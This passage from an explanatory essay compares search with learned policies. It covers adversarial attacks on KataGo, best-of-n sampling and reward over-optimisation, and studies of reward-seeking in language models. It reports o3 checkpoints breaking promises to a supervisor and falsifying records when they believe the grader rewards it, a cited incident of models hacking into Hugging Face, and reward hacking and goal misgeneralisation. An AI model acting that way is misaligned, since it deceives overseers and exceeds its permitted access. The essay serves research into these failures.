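| 1 (network alone) | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

A search of only five simulations did not help, and with one added stone it did slightly worse than the network alone. In such a small search, a single overrated position can probably decide the move. Between 25 and 50 simulations, KataGo became much harder to fool. In one of the positions that still fooled it at 50, the network's prior on the right move was so low that the search had not yet found how good the move was. A long enough search would find this.

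Each percentage is the share of games in which at least one of about 600,000 altered positions led to a bad move, not the error rate per position. If the errors were independent, two errors per million positions would be enough to produce the 68% in the last row. Lan and colleagues also looked for new positions at each search budget, so the table cannot show how often a larger search corrects the network's mistake in a given position.

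Their method also favours search in a less obvious way. They used KataGo itself, with 800 simulations and a hint about the original best move, to judge which moves were mistakes. Positions that this larger search also misjudged would not have counted, so the study could only find errors that more search can correct, at least with a hint.

KataGo's mistakes were also subtler with search. Amateur players recognised all the sampled mistakes the network made without search, but only 70% of those it made with search, and they could not verify the rest.

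Part of the problem was the input to KataGo's network, which includes the latest moves as well as the board. The added stones appeared as the latest moves. When Lan and colleagues averaged the network's output over two versions of the recent history, one-stone attacks on the network alone succeeded in 58% of games instead of 84%. That is a lower success rate than with 25 simulations, and the averaging needs only one extra pass through the network. The result also supports another research group's objection that a history in which KataGo has just played a pointless move is unrealistic.

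### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for weaknesses that an opponent could reach by playing normal moves from an empty board. They trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat one version of KataGo. The adversary learns in much the same way as AlphaZero, except that it plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. When it searches, it uses KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies.

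Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game while it was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with about 0.1% of the computation used to train KataGo. Lan and colleagues object that these games count as wins only under a scoring rule for computers, which treats doomed stones as if they were alive. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

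The researchers trained a second adversary against the version of KataGo that could not pass early, gradually increasing KataGo's search to 131,072 visits per move. This used about 14% as much computation as training KataGo and produced the strategy now known as the cyclic attack.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary first gets KataGo to form a large ring around a small group of the adversary's stones. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website about the attack, explains that the adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, which is usually easy. Instead it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the entire ring, and KataGo loses so many stones that it loses the game.

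The second adversary also beats the ordinary version of KataGo, which has no block on early passes.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 41 of 50 |
| 10 million | 36 of 50 |

The results were similar for the version with the block, with the adversary winning 1,048 of 1,048 games against the network alone and 1,007 of 1,052 at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but the decline from 97% is too large to be chance.

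The adversary wins despite being so weak at Go that amateurs beat it easily. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 search visits per move.

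### Why so much search does not find the danger

For most of a typical game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 99%, and it often falls sharply just one move before the adversary captures the ring. Because the value network rates nearly every earlier position as a win, the search can detect the danger only by following a line of play almost to the capture.

Suppose the capture is 12 moves away and a third of the simulations follow the right line at each step. Then one simulation in 3¹², or about 530,000, reaches the capture. A search of 4,096 visits would most likely never reach it, while a search of ten million would reach it about 19 times. Once the search has reached the capture, it sends more simulations that way, so 19 may be enough to change the move it chooses. But the adversary's position is often won many moves before the capture, and by then no move can save KataGo.

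The share of simulations on the right line may well be less than a third. KataGo's search uses the same network to propose moves for both players, so it gives a low prior to any plan whose purpose the network does not recognise. The adversary's search avoids this problem by using a different network for its opponent's moves than for its own.

Wang and colleagues also found signs of the fault inside the network. They compared its activations on a position with a ring and on the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The activations were fairly similar up to the 25th layer, then differed strongly in a few channels of the 26th. When KataGo's developer later trained the network on such positions, mostly the same channels changed.

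Like the altered mazes, these games fit Turner's account of search better than Gwern's, because for most of the game KataGo's search leads it towards positions that the network wrongly rates as winning. Gwern's account correctly predicts that more search helps, but KataGo needed about 2,400 times as much search to raise its share of wins from 3% to 28%. Wang and colleagues cite a similar attack by another team, which won 90% of games against a copy of AlphaZero without search and 65% against the same program with 800 visits.

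Neither sample is typical of unfamiliar positions in general, because of how the researchers found the positions. The adversary trained against a version of KataGo that used search, so it learned to reach positions where search fails. Sandmann and colleagues chose their chess puzzles in nearly the opposite way, so the puzzles were easier for search to solve. The attack proves that an opponent can reach positions where even a huge search doesn't correct the network's error, but such positions may be rare in normal play.

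### Retraining KataGo against the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against the new network, which used only 32 visits per move. The old network had lost most of its games to the same adversary even with ten million visits per move. Against this attack, a small amount of relevant training helped far more than search, as extra brick positions did in the tic-tac-toe experiment.

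The improvement did not carry over to variations of the attack. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the new network, and the adversary began to win again with a slightly different ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues repeated this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) with later versions of KataGo, for which the developer had added more examples of the attack.

A more systematic defence alternated, over nine rounds, between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final network beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds but lost to the last one and to a new one trained separately. The defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play, as the original beat the final network in 66% of games at 4,096 visits.

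| KataGo network | Attack | Adversary's wins with less search | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 47% at 4,096 visits | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 75% at 4,096 visits | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Last adversary of the series | 59% at 4,096 visits | 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 |

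The adversaries differ from row to row, so the rising figures for 2023 and 2024 do not mean that KataGo became easier to beat. Within each row, only KataGo's search budget changes. More search always helped KataGo, but by very different amounts. The adversary still won more than half of its games against the May 2024 network when KataGo used 16 times as much search. In the last row, eight times as much search stopped the attack almost completely.

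The difference may come from how far ahead KataGo has to search. The separately trained adversary wins when KataGo fills the last empty point next to its own stones, letting the adversary capture them at once. According to Tseng and colleagues, any other move would avoid this. A search only a move or two deep would find the capture. In the other attacks, the ring may be beyond saving long before it is captured.

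Another attack from the same study fits this explanation. Its adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones as if it could win them back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo's simulator applies that rule exactly, so searching a few moves ahead can reveal the problem. The adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but its win rate fell more at higher visit counts than the cyclic attacks' win rates did.

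Tseng and colleagues also checked whether extra search helps KataGo less against these adversaries than against a normal opponent. For comparison, they measured how quickly KataGo improves with more search when it plays a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. None of their defended networks improved as quickly against the strongest adversaries.

KataGo's use of a convolutional network may have been one cause. Such a network combines information from neighbouring points, and KataGo's developer suspected that it learns a local method for judging groups that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program based on a transformer, which can compare distant points directly. By their estimate, it plays at the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits per move. An adversary adapted to this program still won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, so convolution cannot be the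 whole explanation. Another team's network, which combines both designs, resisted the attack better but remained vulnerable.

Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes these misjudgements. A program that plays only against itself faces opponents that misjudge the same positions it does, so neither side learns to build such a ring of stones or to punish one. These positions stay rare in training however many games the program plays. The researchers suggest training against a varied population of opponents, as some programs for other games do, but have not tested this in Go.

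## Language models that sample or reason before they answer

KataGo has the exact rules of Go, but a language model asked to fix a program or plan a trip usually has no simulator, no short list of possible actions and no agreed final score. The model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and each token takes one pass through the network. People seldom type the same long request twice, so almost every state is unvisited.

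Developers add search to language models in three main ways. In best-of-n, the model writes n complete answers and a scorer picks one. In tree search, a scorer also judges unfinished answers, and an outside program extends the promising ones. A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, without such a program to steer it. The scorer in the first two methods may be an exact check, such as a set of tests that code must pass, or a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

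| Procedure | What it searches | What scores the candidates | What training did in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Complete answers | A separate scorer, once per answer | The proposals, and the scorer if it is learned |
| Tree search | Unfinished answers or sequences of moves | A separate scorer, at many points | The proposals, usually the scorer, and often the prediction of what happens next |
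| Reasoning in text | Ideas that the model writes down in turn | The model's own judgement, plus any tests it can run | The proposals, the judgement and the method of searching |

### Drawing many answers and keeping one

If the model gives a certain good answer with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once among n independent samples is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each sample has probability p = 0.001 of being the good answer, the chance of getting it at least once is 1.6% with 16 samples and 63% with 1,000. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 samples. With a perfect scorer, best-of-n returns the good answer with these same probabilities, if no other answer is as good.

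We can also calculate how far best-of-n moves the model from its usual behaviour. Let u be the share of the model's possible answers that score below a given answer. For a single sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, its probability density is n·u^(n−1). The average logarithm of that density is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

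The formula gives a divergence of 1.8 for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 12.8 for a million. If some answers tie, the true divergence is smaller. Best-of-n also cannot make any answer more than n times as likely as it was in a single sample.

### A search limited by its own proposals

This cap matters most in unfamiliar cases, where the model may give the right answer a very low probability. Suppose the mouse that trained behind a closed door is standing on E, and its network gives a 97% probability to "right" in D, E, A and B, 97% to "down" in C, and 1% to every other move. The only five-move plan that reaches the cheese begins with "left" and "up", so the network samples it with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.97³, or about one in 11,000. Trying each of the 1,024 possible five-move plans once in an exact simulator would find the cheese, but trying 1,024 plans sampled from the network would find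 it only 9% of the time.

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens. It cannot try them all, so the search has to start from what the model is likely to write.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turned this limit into a theorem. They measure how well the original model covers good answers by

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

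where π_ref gives the original model's probabilities and π* is a better policy to compare it with. If π* always gives a single answer, C is one divided by the original model's probability of that answer. They measure the scorer by ε², its average squared error over answers drawn from the original model. For any method of choosing among samples, they proved that there are tasks on which it falls short of π* by at least

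$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Suppose the model gives the best answer once in a thousand tries, and the scorer is off by 1 on one answer in a thousand and exactly right on the rest. Then C is 1,000, ε² is 0.001 and the shortfall can be at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Drawing more samples does not help. A scorer with a tiny average error can still be completely wrong about the rare best answer, because the average mostly reflects answers the model usually gives. In an unfamiliar case, C and ε² are both likely to rise, because the right answer becomes rarer and the scorer is scoring text unlike the text it was trained on.

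### When the scorer is wrong

A larger sample is more likely to contain a rare good answer, but also more likely to contain a rare bad answer that scores too highly. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time. One answer in a thousand is wrong but scores higher than any correct one, and all other wrong answers score lower than any correct one. Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring of n answers, so it returns a correct answer if the sample contains at least one correct answer and none of the high-scoring wrong ones. The probability of this is 0.999ⁿ − 0.699ⁿ.

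| Samples | Divergence from the original model | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 76% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 98% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 7.0 | 5% |

The average score of the chosen answer rises throughout the table. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking. It can happen with any scorer that makes mistakes, including a set of tests that a broken program can pass.

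Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller ones. With d as the square root of the divergence, the large model's score followed roughly

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

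where α and β have different values for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning (RL). The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. If the peak came at d = 2, which takes about 150 samples, it would take some 24 million samples to lose the whole gain. Best-of-n therefore over-optimises slowly, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

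Huang and colleagues also found that, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, several language models' accuracy first rose with n and then fell, while the rating from a learned reward model kept rising. They proved that best-of-n can be close to the best possible method if n is well chosen and the original model covers good answers evenly, but that it gets worse once n passes a critical size.

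Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, draws samples in the same way but accepts or rejects each one at random, with a probability that depends on its score. A penalty controls how far the accepted answers can depart from the model's usual ones. Past a certain point, drawing more samples no longer changes the result, so accuracy does not fall. The penalty limits the answers much as the prior limits a MuZero search, and it has the same drawback in unvisited states.

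### Sampling or training on the same score

Instead of searching for a high score every time, developers can train the model to produce high-scoring answers directly. They usually subtract a penalty for divergence from the original model, with weight β. The policy that maximises score minus penalty is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where r(y) is the score of answer y. Suppose one answer scores 1 and every other answer scores 0. With β = 0.1, the exponential makes the good answer about 22,000 times more likely relative to the others, which takes it from 0.1% to 96%. Best-of-n would need about 3,100 samples for the same success rate, each time someone asked the question. The trained model needs one.

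Training also has to find the answer before it can reinforce it. If the answer has a probability of 0.001, the model writes it about once in 1,000 attempts. On a question that was not in training, the trained model depends on what it generalises, while best-of-n can apply the scorer to new answers. Jones measured the same trade-off between training and search in Hex. If the scorer is wrong, training on it also builds its errors into the model, whereas a developer can undo best-of-n by turning it off.

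Training can also take a model much further from the original than best-of-n can. The divergence of best-of-n is always below log n. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) proves that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a common method in which an automatic check scores the result, has no such limit on how odd a model's language can become. Training a model to imitate examples does have a limit. In Koller's experiments, strange language appeared specifically when the model was learning new kinds of reasoning that nobody could elicit from the original model. If that finding is right, RLVR can teach behaviour that best-of-n on the original model would practically never find.

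### Searching one step at a time

A tree search can find long answers that best-of-n would almost never sample in full. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right with probability 0.7. A complete attempt then succeeds 0.08% of the time, and at least one of four attempts, which take 80 steps in total, succeeds 0.3% of the time. If the program instead draws four versions of each step and a perfect scorer keeps a correct one whenever there is one, it also generates 80 steps but succeeds 85% of the time.

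This depends heavily on the scorer. If it picks a wrong version in 5% of the steps where a right one was available, the success rate falls to 30%. Scoring an unfinished proof is harder than checking a finished one, just as a chess middlegame is harder to score than a checkmate.

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues compared a search that a program runs around a language model with one that the model writes out itself, using chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. They first trained a model on games written as text to predict the next position, suggest moves and estimate their value. In the external version, Monte Carlo tree search used this model for all three, without a game engine. In the internal version, they trained the model to write a whole search tree as text, followed by its choice of move.

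Both kinds of search made the model considerably stronger, and the external search reached grandmaster level in chess while examining far fewer positions than a chess engine does. Like MuZero's search, the external search compares only numbers that come from a trained network, so if the network overrates a fortress, the search does too. In the internal search, the model also learned the procedure for growing the tree from training. An unfamiliar position could in principle disrupt that procedure as well, for example by leading the model to write an illegal move or stop too early.

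### Reasoning as a learned search

Reasoning models do more than copy a fixed search procedure. A network can do some planning within a single pass, but a pass has a fixed number of layers. A model that writes a thousand tokens of reasoning gets a thousand passes, and each pass can read the intermediate results written in earlier ones. The model can list two approaches, follow one until it fails, and return to the other.

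*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes how developers train models to reason before they answer. They first train a model to predict a large amount of text from the web, then train it on written examples of reasoning, and finally use reinforcement learning on about a million environments, such as programming tasks. The reinforcement learning stage now generally takes more computation than the first stage. For one model, Beam, it took four weeks on 10,500 processors and more than 100 million attempts at tasks.

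A trained language model can search over possible answers without comparing them by expected reward. When fixing a bug, for example, it can reject one change because the program would still crash and choose another because it stops the crash. This search judges changes by whether they accomplish the task. Another model could judge them by expected score, rejecting a change because a hidden test would probably catch it. The two models may write the same code throughout training, but act very differently once the highest-scoring change is no longer the one that best accomplishes the task.

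Unlike the mouse's policy network, a language model can also read that the goal or the grader has changed and use that in its reasoning. Whether it does so, and whose goal its reasoning serves, depends on its training.

### Do models inherit the pursuit of reward from human text?

Gwern thinks a language model will optimise reward if it is clever enough and knows enough about its situation, even though developers trained it further with a model-free method. People use models of the world to plan towards reward, and a language model has learned to imitate people in an enormous range of situations, so he thinks it has also learned to plan. He considers the model-free methods in Turner's essay the wrong class of algorithm for understanding modern language models.

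One reply is that people do not pursue reward in this way. Many would refuse to leave their families for a machine that gave them a lifetime of pleasant experiences, even if they believed it would work. Human writing is full of plans, but they are plans to finish a bridge, win an election or get a child to school. A model that imitates this writing would learn to plan towards whatever goal the text suggests. A grader's approval is only one such goal, although text about exams and job interviews contains many plans for winning it.

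Gwern's argument is stronger as a claim about ability. Turner has acknowledged that a language model can already reason about reward by the time reinforcement learning begins. Researchers can test whether it acts on that reasoning.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test for a tendency they call reward-seeking, closely related to Turner's idea of a reward optimiser. They measure how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs change about the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

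Højmark and colleagues trained the models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, that present claims about what the grader rewards as common knowledge. Putting these claims in a prompt would not work well, because some are implausible and a capable model may recognise the prompt as a test and behave accordingly. The documents never describe how AI models respond to the grader's preferences, to avoid giving the models behaviour to copy.

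In early trials, a single claim gave ambiguous results. A model that learned that the grader likes single quotation marks in code might conclude that users like them too, and use them to please the users. Højmark and colleagues therefore made two copies of each model with opposite beliefs. One learned that the grader wants single quotes and users want double quotes, and the other learned the reverse. If R is how often a copy uses single quotes, the measure is

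$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants single}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants double})$$

where logit R is log(R/(1−R)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. Using log-odds keeps the measure comparable for habits that are already very common or very rare.

They first checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each of which they had trained to please one party, either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three sets of tasks, it identified the right party for the grader and leadership versions but showed the user version leaning slightly towards the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and the user version had learned its role least well, so the method may not be at fault.

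They then applied it to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. This run aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three harmless coding style habits, six pairs of parties (drawn from the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law) and both directions of belief. They measured the style of the code on 14 sets of tasks.

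On average across all the tasks, the checkpoints sided with the grader more as training went on. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the gap changed little. The rise was clear on short programming tasks and on tasks where the model could break a promise, but weaker and mixed on two other sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, including that later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, and found none that accounted for the results. Better absorption is also a less likely explanation because it should have widened the gaps between the other parties too.

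A second experiment tested whether the model would break a promise, which matters more than its choice of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. Half the copies believed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other half believed the reverse. The table shows how often each half broke the promise.

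| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewards finishing, it broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents. The pattern was similar in a task about falsifying records, where the gap was small early in training and large late in training.

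This is the language-model counterpart of moving the cheese after training. A policy that only repeated what had earned reward would not be expected to change its quotation marks, or start keeping its promises, after reading about a grader's preferences. The late checkpoint did change, without further reward or an outside search program, in a situation that never came up in its reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that a trained policy can carry the pursuit of reward into new states, at least in programming tasks and others that resemble its training. The policy pursues whatever it believes the grader prefers, and in this case its belief was false.

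The results are also relevant to Gwern's claim. Both checkpoints learned from the same human text, so inheritance from that text alone cannot explain why the later one was so much more sensitive. More likely, the model learned the concept of a grader from the text and learned to act on it through reinforcement learning.

### How general is it?

Training a model to cheat seems to have a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in programming tests. For one stylistic habit, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. These results don't show how much of this large difference comes from the models themselves and how much from how well each learned the documents.

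In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a participant in a training course for AI safety researchers tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not replicate the effect. Olmo 3 differs from o3 in too many ways for this to refute the original result, but it does show that a model can undergo some reinforcement learning without ending up with a measurable lean towards its grader.

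Meinke (2026), who worked on the o3 experiments, takes the stronger view in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that current models fairly consistently become reward-seekers. Meinke distinguishes this from reward hacking, which means getting reward through actions the designers did not intend. A well-known game-playing agent was reward hacking when it learned to drive a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race, but it had no concept of a grader and so could not have sought a grader's approval. A model that considers faking its test results but decides against it because a grader would notice is a reward-seeker, even though it behaves well.

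To illustrate the difference in new situations, Meinke cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Training had surely never rewarded that action, so Meinke concludes that the models worked it out because they were pursuing high scores. An agent like the one with the boat would be much less likely to come up with such a plan. But a model determined to finish its task might also have broken in. To separate the two motives, researchers would need to apply something like the paired beliefs from the o3 experiments to the same situation.

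Some evidence also comes from models' internal activations. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents easily exploited training environments differently from others. Steering the model's activations away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This suggests that the model used the representation to earn reward, even when its written reasoning did not mention a grader.

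### Why reward-seeking might spread in training

A simple calculation shows how training can spread a habit of thought. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in a share p of its attempts. Those attempts succeed with probability a, and the others with probability b. The expected reward is pa + (1−p)b, and its slope with respect to the log-odds of p is

$$p\,(1-p)\,(a-b)$$

Training therefore makes the habit more common as long as a is greater than b. If p is small, this effect is very weak because the habit hardly ever occurs. Meanwhile, the other attempts improve as the model learns tricks specific to that environment, and the effect stops once b reaches a.

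*Physics of RL*, an essay that mathematically models the competition between reward-seeking and environment-specific tricks, finds two ways for reward-seeking to win in a single environment. It can start with an advantage that the tricks are slow to erase, or it can improve faster than they do. Having many environments gives it another advantage, because a habit of working out what the grader rewards can carry over from one environment to the next, while a trick for one environment may be useless elsewhere.

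As a simplified example, suppose a stays at 0.6 while b rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.6 over 100 updates with a step size of 0.1. When p is small, each update lowers the odds against reward-seeking by about the step size times the gap between a and b, and these reductions add up to about 1 over the 100 updates. If the odds start at 99 to 1 against, a single environment lowers them to about 98 to 1. But if the habit carries over perfectly to new environments and the tricks do not carry over at all, each environment lowers the odds further.

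| Share of attempts with reward-seeking at the start | Environments needed for it to reach half of all attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 100 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 0.01% | about 10,000 |

A habit that starts out ten times rarer needs ten times as many environments. *Physics of RL* finds a similar relation in its fuller model, roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. The relation also held in simulations where the environments differed from one another, provided that reward-seeking helped on average and carried over at least as well as the direct skills. By the arithmetic in the table, a million environments would be more than enough even for a habit that initially appears in one attempt in 100,000, but real habits do not carry over perfectly.

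*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops this approach into a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework splits the change in how often a trait appears into the separate training pressures that cause it, so that researchers can measure each one. The paper tests it on several models and training set-ups. Such measurements could help test the main hypothesis of *Physics of RL*, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The simplified example suggests that this could be true even if total training stays the same. If developers spread the same number of attempts over more environments, the model gets less practice at each environment's own tricks, so reward-seeking keeps its advantage for longer.

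This fits the steady rise in the o3 run, but it does not prove that variety caused the rise, because the amount of training also increased. Olmo 3 might have had too little variety, too little training or too small an advantage from thinking about the grader. To isolate the effect of variety, researchers could train copies of one model on 100 and on 10,000 environments, using equal computation, and then apply the test with paired beliefs to both.

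Other things a model can learn carry over to unvisited states as well as reward-seeking does. In a comment on *Physics of RL*, one reader points out that arithmetic is useful in many environments and has nothing to do with graders. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is a natural goal for a model because it is simple and involves no unnecessary reasoning, but that other goals with the same properties are about as plausible.

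Another objection is that the mathematical model treats skill at earning reward by thinking about the grader as separate from ordinary skill at the task. A programmer who works out exactly what an examiner wants still has to write the program. If reward-seeking depends on ordinary skill and also requires extra reasoning, training may favour just doing the task wherever the grader is hard to fool. *Physics of RL* acknowledges that the separation is unrealistic, but predicts that a more realistic version would help reward-seeking, because reward-seeking could then use whatever skill the language model had already learned.

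## Which reward is maximised, and what that means for safety

A reasoning model that learns what its grader rewards can pursue it in situations it never met in training. KataGo's search, by contrast, led it into lost positions because a network had misjudged them. To see which designs lead to which kind of failure, we can compare how four agents respond to the same change.

### A coin that moves

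In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a randomly generated level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the run. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained policy networks on levels where the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still crossed the levels skilfully but mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end.

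*CoinRun* (2023) compares an agent trained this way with a baseline that randomly chooses between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. The trained agent got the coin 59.1% of the time. The baseline still got it 55.5% of the time, because the coin often lies in its path. The trained agent's small lead may come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

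*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) let such an agent ask a supervisor for help. Asking improved its results, but methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask requested help only after the agent had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that its internal state does not represent the coin.

Langosco and colleagues tested only policy networks, so the claims below about searching agents in CoinRun are inferences. The closest experiments are those with altered mazes, where AlphaZero had an exact simulator and an outdated network.

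An agent that searches with an exact simulator, the true reward and no trained network has no habit of running right. It takes the coin if any path in its search tree reaches it. Until the search finds such a path, every action scores 0, so the agent would fail by wandering, not by running past a coin that its search had found. If the coin is 30 steps away and the agent has two useful actions at each step, a full tree has about a billion paths.

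The same search could use a value function from the original training. Langosco and colleagues used PPO, which trains a value function alongside the policy, so they could examine what the value function had learned. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference.

Suppose γ is 0.99, no estimate exceeds 10, and the search examines every path to depth h. A coin that the agent reaches on its k-th step contributes 10 × 0.99^(k−1), while a leaf contributes at most 10 × 0.99^h. A coin within the tree therefore contributes more than any leaf, so the agent takes it. If the coin is outside the tree, the agent goes to the end wall and stays there, because the leaves around it still have estimates close to 10. A selective search is less reliable because its leaves lie at different depths. For example, a leaf one step away with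 an estimate of 9.5 contributes 9.4, more than the 8.3 from a coin 20 steps away.

Adding a search guided by the value function could replace the policy's mistaken goal with a different one. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent went straight through all 114 times it got there, although the value function rated the position just before the wall highest. The policy had learned to move right, while the value function had learned to assign high value to the wall.

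The fourth agent searches with a reward model learned from the same levels. Touching the coin and reaching the end wall always coincided in those levels, so the model could fit the data by rewarding either. If it learned to reward the wall, the search will pass the coin however many simulations it runs, because the model assigns no reward for touching the coin. MuZero could have this problem because it learns to predict reward from its own games.

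Reward models make mistakes of this kind. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes models, trained on comparisons between pairs of behaviours, that predicted unseen preferences about as well as those in their training data but still encouraged poor behaviour. In a task where a robot feeds a person, the model rewarded a low signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of a small distance, so a robot could score better by moving the spoon past the mouth. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion and compares it to CoinRun.

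| Agent | What it does when the coin moves | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network | Runs right, usually ignoring the coin | Tested |
| Search with exact simulator and true reward | Takes the coin if the search reaches it, otherwise wanders | Reasoning |
| The same search with the old value function | Usually takes a coin within reach, otherwise goes to the end wall | Reasoning, with similar results in altered mazes |
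| Search on a learned reward model | Aims for the coin only if the model learned to reward coins | Reasoning |

### Two kinds of failure

Langosco and colleagues call the CoinRun failure goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in new states but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The other kind of failure is reward misspecification, in which the designers write down the wrong reward and the agent gets a lot of it. The two differ in how well the agent scores on the reward it was trained on. An agent that runs past the coin scores 0, while the boat that circled to collect points scored highly.

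A third possibility is that the agent fails to do anything sensible. To distinguish this from pursuing a wrong goal, Langosco and colleagues compare how well pursuing some reward and following an arbitrary rule each explain the agent's behaviour. In a small grid world, their method gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location, and 7% to one that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. They consider goal-directed failures more dangerous, because a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

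The four agents are not equally prone to the two failures. Suppose a bug in CoinRun also gives 10 points for touching a torch, and torches appear only in new levels. The policy network would probably run past the torch, as it runs past the coin. The search with the true reward would go to the torch whenever that was the quicker way to score. This search has no learned goal that could generalise wrongly, but it is fully exposed to errors in the reward, including ones that never came up in training.

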